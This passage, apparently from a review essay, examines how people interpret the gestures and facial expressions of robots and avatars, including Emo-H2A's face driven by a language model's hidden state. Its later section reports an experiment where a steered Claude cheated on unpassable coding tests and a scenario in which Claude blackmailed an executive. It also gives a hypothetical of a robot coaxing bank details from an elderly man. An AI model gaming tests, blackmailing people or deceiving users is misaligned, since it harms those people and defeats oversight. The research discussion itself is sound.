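When participants later watched videos of Nexi and chose from five options for what it was doing, most identified each gesture correctly. Guessing would have produced 20% correct answers, but 97% recognised the hand touch, 96% the face touch and 91% the crossed arms. Only 64% recognised the lean, probably because a flat video hides movement away from the viewer.

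### Gestures with nothing behind them

With Ameca, nobody outside the company could confirm what caused the glance, and with Alice, nobody recorded what the man thought. The Nexi experiment provides both pieces of information. Participants recognised the gestures and trusted the robot less. Because of random assignment, crossed arms were equally likely whatever Nexi was going to do with its tokens, so participants could learn nothing from them about its intentions in the game.

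If the first experiment was right, the same gestures carry some information when a person makes them, so relying on them would be a reasonable habit. The habit would stop working when an experimenter or animation software chose the gestures for unrelated reasons, and an observer could not detect the change from the gestures alone.

DeSteno's team left open how participants used Nexi's gestures. They may have attributed selfish intentions to the robot, or they may have responded to the gestures without forming any view about its mind. Only the first would be a misreading of intent. The trust ratings are some evidence for it, but being asked whether a robot is trustworthy also encourages people to think of it as having intentions.

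The robot experiment shows that people respond instinctively to these gestures even when the gestures are meaningless. It did not test whether people who make the gestures are selfish, and no experiment on a robot could test that. It therefore cannot support Scientific American's conclusion that this line of research "vindicates our instincts" about other people.

### A failed replication in people

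It is doubtful that the gestures mean anything in people. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes. The students then learned that they would play a similar game, in which they could keep $3 or transfer it to another group member, who would receive double. Coders counted the four gestures using instructions from DeSteno.

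Students who made the gestures more often were no more likely to keep the money (the odds ratio was 0.97, where 1 means no relationship). The gestures also didn't affect what others expected these students to do, whether the guesser had taken part in the conversation or watched it on video. The students correctly guessed 109 of the 206 decisions made towards them, and chance would have produced about 108.

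Manson and colleagues suggest four reasons for the different result:

- A gesture in a group of three may not be directed at either of the other two, so it says less about how someone will treat one of them.
- Their game offered only two choices, whereas the token game offers five and could detect smaller differences.
- DeSteno's students came from the same pool and had less protection against their partners learning what they had done, so some may have been guarding their reputations.
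- The four gestures came out of one set of data, with no strong theory to explain why these four mattered and the other eight did not.

The last reason casts the most doubt on the original finding, given how the team chose the gestures. The replication was not exact, but coders could count the gestures of 90 people, compared with 42 in the original. Manson and colleagues did not find even a consistent trend in the expected direction.

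Lee and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They trained a program to predict how many tokens each person would give from how often and how long that person and their partner made the four gestures. Its average error was 0.74 tokens, against 0.83 for always guessing two, but the improvement was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When they added the order of the gestures, the error fell to 0.71 and the improvement became significant. However, they had found the predictive sequences in the same conversations they used to test the program, and had dropped other new features that made its predictions worse, so 0.71 is probably too low. A simpler program in *Modeling the Dynamics of Nonverbal Behavior on Interpersonal Trust for Human-Robot Interactions* (Lee, Knox and Breazeal, 2013) used the four gestures and three positive ones to sort people into high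 and low trust. It was right 69.4% of the time, against 63.9% for always choosing the more common category.

At best, then, the gestures provide a little information about people. If Manson and colleagues are right, the gestures provide none, and Nexi's participants relied on a sign that would have misled them about a person too. It would then be unclear why they relied on it when the people in Manson and colleagues' study did not. Perhaps crossed arms and face touching stand out more on a robot, which makes fewer movements than a person and has no obvious reason to touch its face.

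### Later trust games with robots

Two later experiments from the University of Hamburg tested whether a robot's expressive behaviour affects trust, and they reached opposite results. Both used NICO, the humanoid from Lúčny and colleagues' pointing experiment, whose face lights up to show expressions, though not with Nexi's four gestures.

Zörner, Arts and colleagues (2021), in *An Immersive Investment Game to Study Human-Robot Trust*, put participants in command of a pretend spaceship. Whenever something went wrong, two robots proposed different solutions, and the participant divided seven energy cells between the robots and themselves. The robots ran autonomously, although an experimenter could step in. The researchers filled the advice with incomprehensible jargon so that participants had to go by their impression of each robot. Gaze, facial expressions and gestures increased participants'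 trust in the robots (p = 0.0008). This makes it more plausible that Nexi lost some trust because it made fewer ordinary gestures.

*The Emotional Dilemma* (Becker, Rueda and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 41 people who played 16 rounds of a coin game with a robot while an operator sat out of sight. Each player entrusted between one and ten coins to the other, who could keep them or return them at double the value. For one group, the robot responded to the person's decision with a happy or sad face, a matching gesture, and a "Hooray!" or "Owww". For the other group, it stayed neutral. The emotions did not affect how the robot played. In both groups, it returned the coins in every round except the eighth, and a formula based on its last payoff set how many it entrusted.

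People nevertheless entrusted fewer coins to the emotional robot (6.38 on average, against 6.88) and returned its coins less often (71% of the time, against 82%). They also reported more anxiety. The evidence for the first two differences is weaker than their p-values (0.015 and 0.001) suggest, because the tests appear to treat each person's 16 rounds as independent.

Expressive behaviour can therefore raise or lower trust in a robot without indicating how it will act. The setting probably matters as much as the movement. Arora and colleagues' avatar Alex folded his arms as one of his thinking gestures, but the same animation, used to fill a wait, may not look thoughtful to someone deciding whether to trust the avatar with a payment.

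## A virtual speaker whose face contradicts her words

An experimenter triggered Nexi's gestures by clicking buttons. Some newer systems let a language model choose the expression. *Xpress* (2025) describes one for robots, in which the model bases its choice on the dialogue and the social situation. In *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026) tested both how much the choice depends on the information the model receives and how people read a face that contradicts the words.

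The speaker is an animated woman with fixed lines. The researchers wrote six short scenes for her and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write twelve more. A different language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose her facial movements, gaze, head movements and tone of voice. Her words and facial movements therefore came from separate sources, as they do in a system like Tokkio.

### Irony, softening and leakage

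A *mismatch* is a face, gesture or tone that conveys something different from the words. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella sort mismatches by what they do for the speaker.

An ironic speaker wants the listener to notice the contradiction. In one scene, a woman has waited all day for a colleague's part of a report, which arrives ten minutes before the deadline. "Got it, thanks. Just in time," she says, with a lopsided smile and lowered brows. The researchers call this "strengthening", because the face reinforces what she really means.

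Softening, which the paper calls "mitigating," is also deliberate, but the speaker means the words. For example, a mother looks warm as she tells her 15-year-old son "We need to work on these grades," so that the criticism hurts less.

Leakage is involuntary. For example, a woman whose best friend has just announced a move across the country says, "I'm really happy for you," but her face shows some of the distress she is trying to hide.

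### What the model chose from the words alone

The researchers gave Claude four amounts of information about each scene and counted how often it chose a mismatch:

| Information about the scene | Mismatches in 18 scenes |
|---|---|
| The line alone | 4 |
| The line and the preceding dialogue | 12 |
| The line, the dialogue and a description of the situation | 16 |
| All of this, and which mismatch to show | 18 |

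No scene went from a mismatch back to a match when the model received more information. The two scenes that still needed an explicit instruction both involved softened criticism.

The expression a model suggests for a line can depend on the scene around it. In one example, a theatre director tells the lead actor that their opening night was "a complete disaster", although it ended in a standing ovation. When the researchers gave the model a similar line on its own, it suggested a furrowed brow, a downturned mouth and a slow shake of the head. Given the whole scene, it suggested a suppressed smile, a brief mock frown and a deadpan voice.

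Even four out of 18 is probably high for an ordinary face program, because the prompt told Claude that faces and words sometimes disagree. In early trials without this reminder, Claude tended to choose only matching behaviour. The figure of 16 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers designed every scene to suit a mismatch and included none in which the speaker should look as she sounds. The extra information may have helped the model judge when a mismatch was appropriate, or it may just have made mismatches more likely overall.

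### What a matching face is worth

A face program that receives only the text will mostly repeat it and, like Tokkio's face, can't reveal more about the language model than the words do. Suppose an avatar tells a customer "This is the best plan for you" with a warm, open expression. The language model may have picked the plan because it suits the customer or because its prompt contained an instruction to sell it. The sentence is equally likely to produce a warm face in either case, so the expression adds no evidence that the recommendation is sincere.

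People can still respond to a face that only repeats the words. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on a building site. When the robot failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust in a material-delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task. The same failure always triggered both the sad face and the apology, so the face was no better evidence of regret than the apology, and the experiment can't show how much of the recovery was due to the face.

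Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella recommend giving face programs the dialogue and the situation as well as the words. That should make avatars more lifelike, but it also creates a new way for users to be misled. Suppose a user tells a companion avatar about a move to another city, and its language model writes "I'm really happy for you." A separate face program with access to the whole conversation might add a flicker of distress, because a close friend would feel some. The distress would be the face program's prediction of how a character in that situation should look, and would not show why the language model wrote the sentence. But the user could easily conclude that the avatar was hiding its sadness.

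In some robots, the software that chooses the facial expressions changes during a conversation. *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* (Fujii, Wu and Minato, 2026) describes such a system for Nikola, the android with the furrowed thinking face. One model writes Nikola's replies and chooses its expressions while it speaks. A smaller model chooses them while it listens, and passes its estimate of the mood to the first model. If Nikola looks doubtful while someone is talking and then answers warmly, the doubt and the warmth come from different models.

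### How viewers read the mismatches

To test the expressions on people, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella transferred Claude's choices to the animated woman by hand. For each line, they made one video with the matching face Claude had chosen from the words alone and another with the contradicting face it had chosen from the full scene. They could not reproduce the tone of voice Claude sometimes specified.

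In the first study, 49 people saw the two versions of a line side by side and picked the speaker with the more positive attitude. For "Just in time", 43 picked the woman with the friendly face over the sarcastic one. For "We need to work on these grades", 46 picked the warm face over the stern one. The words were identical, so viewers had to judge mostly by the face. The result shows that people could tell which face was friendlier, but it doesn't show how much weight they would give a face relative to the words.

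The second study says more about that. Another 39 people watched the four videos one at a time and rated each on five-point scales. These are the averages:

| Line | Face | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | How positive the words were | How positive the face and movements were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Just in time" | Friendly | 2.81 | 1.58 | 4.21 | 4.05 |
| "Just in time" | Sarcastic | 2.40 | 1.94 | 3.79 | 2.97 |
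| "We need to work on these grades" | Stern | 1.57 | 2.98 | 2.36 | 2.23 |
| "We need to work on these grades" | Warm | 1.98 | 2.44 | 3.05 | 3.28 |

The friendlier face raised the rating of positive emotion by 0.41 points with either line. Switching from the critical line to the friendly one, with a similar kind of face, raised it by 0.83 points. Thanks with a sarcastic face still conveyed more positive emotion than criticism with a warm face. The words seem to have mattered about twice as much as the face, though this comparison is rough because the lines came from different scenes.

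The face also affected how people judged the words. They rated "We need to work on these grades" as 0.69 points more positive when the speaker looked warm (p = 0.002), although the wording was the same and a separate question asked about her nonverbal behaviour. The paper's discussion reports the same effect for "Just in time", but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). If the effect on critical words holds for working avatars, a face program can make a language model's criticism seem milder than the text is.

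Viewers also described what the speaker was communicating. One wrote that the sarcastic face expressed "contempt and sarcasm" and contradicted the words. Another thought she was just saying that a deadline had been met, "though she looks angry". Both noticed the contradiction, but only the first viewer took it as part of the message.

#### Telling the three apart

The third study tested whether people could identify the purpose of a mismatch. Its 57 participants saw a matching and a mismatching video for irony, softening and leakage, with no description of the situation. After each video they rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the speaker was being sarcastic or teasing, that she was being indirect on purpose to manage the listener's reaction, and that she was revealing a feeling she had not meant to show.

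Viewers agreed more with each statement when they saw its mismatching video than when they saw the matching version. The average rose from 1.98 to 2.99 for sarcasm and from 2.25 to 2.63 for softening, and the rise for leakage was also significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the average response to the ironic speaker moved from disagreeing that she was sarcastic to being undecided.

Viewers were worse at telling the mismatches apart, though they rated the leakage video higher for unintended feeling than the other two. The ironic video scored higher for sarcasm than the softening one, but not significantly higher than the leakage one, so a woman failing to hide her distress could seem sarcastic. The softening video did not stand out even on the statement meant to describe it. The lack of context made the test hard, and because there was only one video for each purpose, a different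 scene or animation might change the pattern.

Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella want virtual patients to leak feelings so that trainee therapists can practise noticing them, but they warn that the technique could "manufacture apparent sincerity, or apparent emotional leakage" in sales or politics. For example, a sales avatar could look briefly reluctant before mentioning a discount, as if it were offering more than it should. Customers who know that a smile may be scripted might still trust an expression that seems involuntary.

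### Mismatches that nobody intended

Irony, softening and leakage all explain a contradiction by the speaker's state of mind. A robot's or avatar's face may contradict its words just because two programs produced different results or an expression arrived too late.

People can perceive irony that the speaker did not intend. Jacob, Kreifelts and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Emotional Intelligence on the Impression of Irony*, filmed ten professional actors saying sentences such as "I feel great" or "I feel awful" with a happy, neutral or angry face and voice. Nobody told the actors to be ironic. Twenty viewers then labelled each clip as angry, happy, ironic or ambivalent (having mixed feelings). They chose "ironic" for 9.7% of clips in which the words, face and voice matched, 18.7% of slight mismatches and 44.4% of strong ones, such as "I feel great" in an angry voice. They labelled another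 24% of the strong mismatches ambivalent.

When viewers did choose "happy" or "angry" for a strong mismatch, they followed the face and voice rather than the words 91% of the time. In Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella's second study, the words mattered more. One likely reason for the difference is that the actors' voices changed along with their faces, while the animated woman's voice did not.

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that some actors may have slipped into an ironic expression by accident. Viewers also couldn't label a mismatch as a mistake, so they had to explain every mismatch by what the speaker felt or meant. *Attenuated impression of irony* used the same kind of videos and found that the impression of irony was weaker in autistic people.

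#### A robot with reversed emotions

An earlier experiment with a physical robot shows that people can explain a machine's mismatches in the same terms. In *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models*, Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues (2023) used Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Participants discussed emotional pictures with it and sorted them from least to most positive. The language model GPT-3.5 used the last two turns of the conversation to predict which emotion the robot should have.

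Each of the 43 people in the analysis played three games. In one, Furhat showed the predicted emotion. In another, the software reversed it, so the robot smiled when the model predicted a negative emotion and looked sad when it predicted a positive one. In the remaining game, its face showed no emotion. Participants rated the robot as most human-like with matching expressions and least human-like with reversed ones. Twenty-three people liked the game with matching expressions best, 15 chose the one with no expressions, and three chose the one with reversed expressions.

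One participant saw the robot smile while it discussed a sad picture and thought it was "so sad that it was covering it by smiling". Others took a misplaced smile for sarcasm. These were misreadings, because a rule in the software had swapped the expressions. Such contradictions can lead people to attribute more to a machine. A robot that smiles to cover its sadness seems to have a wish to hide the feeling and some idea of what others will think, as well as the feeling itself, which is all that a sad face would suggest.

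Mishra and colleagues say that participants occasionally made such comments, but give no count. The experiment also encouraged people to look for meaning, since the researchers set the expressions to full strength and asked participants to concentrate on the robot's behaviour.

People also sorted the pictures more accurately when the expressions matched. Mishra and colleagues see this as a sign that appropriate emotions help people work with a robot. A simpler possibility is that the face gave hints, like the glances in the guessing game, because a robot's happy expression suggests where to put the picture.

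#### How a mismatch can arise by itself

A face can go wrong even when nobody reverses the emotions. In *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications*, Salehi, Amouei Sheshkal and colleagues (2025) used NVIDIA's Audio2Face to animate two child avatars, Emory and Amelia, from the sound of a synthetic voice. The avatars were for training people who interview children about abuse. Seventy people rated the emotions in short clips, half of them with the sound off.

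Sadness came across well with or without sound, but anger depended heavily on the voice. Emory's angry clip scored 3.83 out of five for anger with sound and 1.43 without, and Amelia's scored 3.11 and 2.17. People often mistook the silent anger for sadness. Even with sound, they rated Amelia's angry clip as more sad (3.71) than angry, although the line began "It's not fair!" The researchers suspect that her soft features and high voice were partly responsible. A trainee might reasonably take an angry child's sadness as a sign of hidden hurt when it could come from the shape of the animated face.

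Gaze can also create a mismatch. When Claude chose expressions for the animated woman, it had her look away most often for leakage and least often for irony. Ameca similarly glanced away before praising its creator, so the robot could seem to be hiding a feeling without anyone intending it to look insincere.

Chance can also make a signal seem to fit the words. Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, had 36 young adults talk about stressful experiences to an avatar. In some conversations, it nodded about every seven seconds while they spoke, with random variation in the timing and regardless of what they said. One participant nevertheless wrote that the avatar "nodded during key emotional moments". At that rate, a speaker gets about eight nods a minute, and some are bound to coincide with something important. However, the nods had no significant effect on rapport, empathy or engagement,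 so this kind of misreading may not much change how people feel towards an avatar.

### When people suspect a mistake

People do not always assume that a machine's contradictory reply is deliberate. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) showed 59 Mandarin speakers short written dialogues. In one, someone says they have eaten fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" Half the participants believed a person had written the replies, and the other half believed an AI companion had. Afterwards, participants could explain a contradictory reply as irony, misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

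Participants called the replies ironic about 70% of the time when they thought a person had written them, and about 55% when they thought an AI had. They attributed about 15% of the supposed human replies to misunderstanding, compared with 39% of the supposed AI replies. In recordings of their brain activity, a response that researchers associate with working out a non-literal meaning was also weaker for irony they thought came from an AI than from a person.

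So people make some allowance for error, even though they still read most of the AI's contradictions as intended. It is uncertain whether they would make the same allowance for a face. Rao and colleagues' participants read text in which a reply contradicted a situation. Many people know that a chatbot can misunderstand a message. They would suspect a similar mistake in an avatar's smile only if they knew that a separate program chose it.

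Fujii and colleagues came close to testing this with Nikola. After talking with the android, 14 people reviewed each of its expressions and marked those that seemed strange in context. About a second after a strange expression, they looked less at Nikola's mouth than after other expressions, and their own mouths moved more over the next second or so. These exploratory results from a small group suggest that people react quickly to a face that doesn't fit. The participants only had to say whether an expression was strange, so the study does not show whether they blamed the software or thought that Nikola was hiding something. Fujii and colleagues propose deliberately mismatching Nikola's speech and face in a future experiment.

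## A robot face driven by the language model's internal state

A robot's face must take its signal from inside the language model to reveal anything about the model that its words don't. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a robot, with silicone skin over 29 motors. The motors follow the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes before it outputs each piece of text.

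Robot faces driven by a language model's internal state are still unusual. *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes mechanical faces that take their speaking and listening movements from audio. Tokkio's avatar also takes its speaking movements from audio.

### Why a labelled face moves late

Robots that get their expressions from a language model often need an emotion label first. In the card game that Mishra and colleagues designed for Furhat, GPT-3.5 received the robot's latest sentence and picked one of six numbered labels. The researchers limited the answer to a single digit to save time. They also made the robot wait about a second before its next sentence, so the expression appeared after the words it belonged to. *Xpress* has a language model write code for each expression. It took about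 seven minutes to prepare the faces for a 500-word story, so its designers generated them in advance.

Liu and colleagues ran adapted versions of both systems on their robot's own computer, an industrial PC with a four-core processor and no graphics card. They timed the first facial movement that depended on the content of the reply:

| System | Label from GPT-4o-mini, over the internet | Label from a small model on the robot |
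|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, one label per reply | 10.2 s | 9.9 s |
| *Xpress*, one label per reply | 9.9 s | 26.5 s |
| *Xpress*, one label per segment | 19.5 s | 93.5 s |
| Emo-H2A, no label | 0.96 s | 0.96 s |

Because each reply had only one label, the face held the same expression for the whole turn, even if the reply opened with sympathy and closed with encouragement.

Writing the reply probably took most of the ten seconds, since Mishra and colleagues' original system needed only about a second to fetch a label. A faster computer would therefore shorten the wait a good deal. So would labelling each sentence as soon as the model finished it, but none of the tested versions did that.

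### From hidden state to motors

A language model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of text it can output. To choose the next piece, it scores each candidate by multiplying the candidate's vector by the hidden state, number by number, and adding up the products. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to come next.

Liu and colleagues used these vectors to build an axis for valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is. They took 50 very positive and 50 very negative words from a dictionary of human ratings, averaged the vectors in each group to get e⁺ and e⁻, and calculated

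v = (e⁺ − e⁻) / ‖e⁺ − e⁻‖

The double bars stand for length, so v is a direction of length one pointing from negative words towards positive ones. A second axis, for arousal, runs from calm to agitated. The software also calculates dominance, or how much in control someone seems, but the face does not use it.

At each piece of text, the software scales the hidden state h to length one and measures how far it points along the axis:

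z = s × (v · h / ‖h‖) + b

The constants s and b, set once for each language model, put the result on a scale from −1 to 1, and the software clips any value outside that range.

Valence and arousal are the coordinates of a point on a two-dimensional map. The map also has 13 fixed reference points, each labelled with one of seven expressions: neutral, happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger. Each reference point gets a weight inversely proportional to its squared distance from the current point, and the weights add up to one. The designers had posed the robot's face by hand for each expression, which gave every motor seven preset positions. The software moves each motor to the weighted average of its presets.

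#### A small example

Suppose that vectors have two numbers each (the robot's model uses 896) and that there are only two words at each end of the axis. The positive words are "joy" (3, 0) and "happy" (1, 2), with an average of (2, 1). The negative words are "grief" (−3, −1) and "awful" (−1, −3), with an average of (−2, −2). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so

v = (0.8, 0.6)

The robot is saying "I'm so sorry you lost your job, but you could find a better one." After "lost", the hidden state is (0, −2). Scaled to length one, it is (0, −1), and its dot product with v is −0.6. If s is 1 and b is 0, valence is −0.6. In this example, arousal is −0.2 and the map has only three reference points: sadness at (−0.8, −0.4), neutral at (0, 0) and happiness at (0.8, 0.4).

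| Expression | Squared distance | 1/d | Weight | Preset for a mouth-corner motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.08 | 12.5 | 81% | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 2.5 | 16% | 0.5 |
| Happiness | 2.32 | 0.43 | 3% | 0.9 |

The motor's target is 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.9, or about 0.19, so the corner of the mouth drops well below its neutral position of 0.5. If the hidden state after "better" is (0, 2) and arousal is 0.2, the same steps give 81% happiness and a target of 0.81. The software smooths the change so the face does not jerk. On the real robot, all this takes 0.7 milliseconds for each piece of text, not counting the language model's running time.

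#### What the number measures

Because v is made from the vectors that the model uses to score its next word, the projection is a rescaled version of

average score of positive words − average score of negative words

In the example, the hidden state after "lost" gives "joy" and "happy" scores of 0 and −4, and "grief" and "awful" scores of 2 and 6. The averages are −2 and 4, so the difference is −6. The robot looks sad because the gloomy words score higher than the cheerful ones as candidates for the next word, whether or not the model then outputs a gloomy word.

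### How well the face followed its commands

Liu and colleagues filmed the robot performing 20 short replies and used face-analysis software to estimate valence from the video. Whenever the commanded valence changed by more than 0.3 within two seconds, they checked whether the filmed face had changed in the same direction. It had in 87.5% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure for arousal was 69.6%. The label-based systems and a version of Emo-H2A with its commands in random order scored between 37% and 49% on valence.

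The 87.5% measures how faithfully the motors and skin carried out the commands. Commands unrelated to emotion would score just as high if they moved the face in the same way. The comparison with the older systems also favors Emo-H2A, because the researchers scored every face against the commands Emo-H2A had sent to its own motors. The other faces were following different instructions, so their low scores show that they moved differently, which doesn't mean their expressions suited the words less.

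Evidence that the axis tracks valence comes from a separate test on words not used to build it. For the robot's model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the axis ranked these words much as human raters had (a correlation of 0.84). Results were similar for five larger models.

#### Sarcasm

Single words are an easy test because they lack the context that can make a positive word like "great" negative in conversation. Liu and colleagues therefore put together 200 sets of short texts, each text describing a situation followed by a quoted remark. Each set included the same remark after a bad situation, where it was sarcastic, and after a good one, where it was sincere. For example, "Well, that's perfect timing" could follow either a missed train or an early one.

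Valence was 0.19 lower for the sarcastic version than for the sincere one at the end of the text, and 0.22 lower on the main positive word in the remark. The sarcastic texts had a valence close to that of a third version, in which the speaker complained openly about the same bad situation.

So the readout depends on more than the current word. But the test does not show that the model recognised sarcasm. The descriptions of the bad situations contained negative words, and the readout would also fall if it only still reflected those earlier words. Liu and colleagues also took these readings from text given to the model, although the robot's face is meant to follow text that the model writes.

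Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotion signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model made by their employer, Anthropic. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) raises a similar objection to their study, which is that a model that just recognises the word "rejected" could produce the same signal as one that tracks how well things are going. One test in the Claude study partly answers this. A user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol. Only one digit differs, but in the later stages of the model's computation, a signal associated with "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose. A large model's emotion signals can therefore depend on what a situation means as well as on the words used to describe it. It is an open question whether this holds for a model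 as small as the robot's.

### What viewers made of it

Twenty people answered two questionnaires of ten items each. For each item, they read a sentence and then watched a silent video of the robot's face. In the first questionnaire, they chose which of the seven expressions the face showed. They were right 85.5% of the time for Emo-H2A and 90.5% of the time for static poses that the researchers had tuned by hand, a small but statistically significant difference. Both figures may overstate how readable the face was, because someone who has just read a sad sentence can guess "sadness" without studying the face.

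The second questionnaire used sentences in which the emotion changes partway through. People chose which of three videos best matched the change:

- Emo-H2A's own movements: 83.5%
- the same movements in random order: 11.5%
- one expression held throughout: 5.0%

The held expression was bound to score low on a question about change. The low score for the random order is more informative, since that face moved as much as Emo-H2A's and differed only in timing. All 20 people preferred the correctly ordered version. The researchers did not test the obvious alternative, the version of *Xpress* that changes expression at turning points in the text.

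Nobody in the study talked with the robot or heard it speak, and it cannot yet move its lips in time with a voice. Lip movement is difficult because the same motors have to form both a smile and the shapes of speech. The expressions also have to match the timing of the voice. At 150 words a minute, a 60-word reply takes 24 seconds to say, but a model that writes 25 pieces of text a second finishes it in about three. If the face changed as the text was written, it would reach the encouraging part of the reply while the voice was still on the first sentence. The software would have to delay each expression until its words were spoken, much as Sophia's software delays speech until the facial movement is ready. Liu and colleagues suggest taking the readout from models that generate sound directly, so that the face and voice are timed together.

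The experiments with the physical robot also used only one language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. It has about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is tiny by current standards, but the researchers repeated the sarcasm test on a model with three billion parameters and got similar results.

### Emotion directions in other language models

Emo-H2A relies on earlier evidence that hidden states arrange emotions in an orderly way. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) fed several models originally neutral sentences that a previous project had rewritten to express different emotions, then looked for the directions in which the hidden states varied most. The main direction ran roughly from anger and fear to happiness and excitement, though nobody had trained the models to arrange emotions this way. In the model the researchers studied most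 closely, the emotions stayed in a similar order along this direction from one stage of the computation to the next.

The arrangement carried over imperfectly to eight collections of human writing in several languages. Simple classifiers that used it picked the right emotion label 39% to 47% of the time on average, which was above chance. Reichman and colleagues also trained a small add-on to push the hidden state of a Llama model towards a chosen emotion, which raised the share of English texts that the model labelled with that emotion from 9% to 83%. They describe this as changing the model's perception of the text. This modest description fits the evidence, because the emotion belonged to something the model was reading.

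*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a valence signal in two small, openly available models. One model formed the signal early in its computation, while the other built it up gradually towards the end. A readout that works at one stage of one model may therefore work poorly at the same stage of another.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied the instruction-following version of the robot's model. A simple classifier could tell positive tweets from negative ones 88.7% of the time from the position of the model's hidden state along eight emotion directions. This information is therefore present, and to test whether the model uses it, the researchers deleted part of the hidden state along those directions and asked the model to classify tweets itself. Its accuracy fell 2.4 percentage points more than after equally large deletions along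 random directions. On film reviews, the extra drop was 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism", because the emotion directions overlap heavily with plain positive and negative sentiment.

Emo-H2A partly answers the question of whether the model uses what the axis measures. The axis is built from the model's own scoring vectors, so a shift along it necessarily changes the balance between positive and negative words. This makes the axis a measure of the tone of the coming words, but gives no reason to think it measures anything deeper.

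### The gap between tone and intention

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, then averaged its hidden states over the stories for each emotion. The resulting directions tracked the emotion relevant to the text at that point, and they worked much the same way for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. The researchers also looked for a signal that lasted as long as a speaker felt an emotion, whatever the speaker was talking about. They found no convincing one, but acknowledge that their methods could have missed it.

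If the small model works similarly, a robot like Emo-H2A would look sad while telling a child about a lost dog and happy when the dog came home. Both expressions would match the story. A child who concluded that the robot itself was upset would be misreading it, even though the expression came from the language model's hidden state.

The gap matters more when someone wants to know what a system is trying to do. Suppose a robot has instructions to get an elderly man's bank details, and its model writes "Don't worry, this will only take a moment, and then we can have a nice chat." Because the text is warm, positive words score highly and the robot smiles. The smile correctly reflects the hidden state but doesn't reveal the instructions. The man can infer from it that the reply is friendly in tone, but not that the robot means well. If he trusts a face more than words, the coupling makes the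 deception more effective.

In an Anthropic experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to write code that would pass a set of tests, but the tests were impossible to satisfy honestly. They artificially strengthened or weakened the "desperate" direction in Claude's hidden state. As they moved from the weakest setting to the strongest, the share of attempts in which Claude cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. Yet in an example they print of Claude cheating with the direction strengthened, the text shows no sign of desperation.

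This is the best argument for connecting a face to the inside of a model, because the hidden state contained something that affected behaviour but did not appear in the words. But Emo-H2A's face probably would not have shown it. Sofroniew and colleagues read a specific emotion about two-thirds of the way through the model's computation. Emo-H2A reads general positivity at the very end, where the model is choosing its next word. A model about to write calm words will probably give calm words high scores at that point.

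A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In a fictional office scenario, an early version of Claude discovered that an executive was having an affair and used this to blackmail him. While it drafted the polite but threatening email, the ordinary signal for anger stayed low, but a separate signal rose that the researchers associate with anger that the situation implies but the speaker does not express. A face driven only by valence and arousal could not show this unexpressed anger. Valence alone would also have been a poor warning, since strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" signal made blackmail less common.

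Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. They stress that this does not imply any subjective experience, and a facial expression driven by these patterns would not imply it either.

#### What the coupling adds

Emo-H2A's face, unlike Tokkio's, can reveal more about the model than the transcript does, because it also reflects candidate words that the model did not output. The same reply can come with different expressions depending on the text before it, which includes instructions the user never sees.

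A customer might ask a robot when a repair will be finished, and the robot's prompt might contain a note that the manufacturer no longer makes the part. The model writes "Let me look into that for you", but words such as "unfortunately" score highly while it produces the reply, so the face falls a little. The customer could correctly infer that there is bad news before the robot tells them. Liu and colleagues have not tested whether people can pick up such hints, or how often a face would fall for no useful reason.

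#### Filtering the signal

A robot face that showed every change in the readout would sometimes be rude, like a receptionist who looked dismayed at each complaint. Liu and colleagues note that people often soften, delay or suppress what they show. The researchers plan an optional stage between the readout and the motors that could do the same, with an explicit off switch.

The simplest such filter multiplies valence by a gain g:

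displayed valence = g × z

With the gain g at 0.3, a strongly negative reading of −0.6 produces a displayed value of −0.18, the same as a mildly negative reading of −0.18 with no filter. An observer who knew that the gain was always 0.3 could calculate the reading from the face. If the software changed the gain to suit the situation, the observer could not tell a mild reading from a strong one that had been scaled down, and part of the expression would again come from a designer's rule about what a robot ought to show.

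Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a language model not to express negative emotion might teach it to conceal the underlying signals instead of removing them. The filter avoids this risk because it doesn't change the model. Software could also record the readout before the filter changed it, although the person talking to the robot would see only the filtered face.

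## How often observers are wrong

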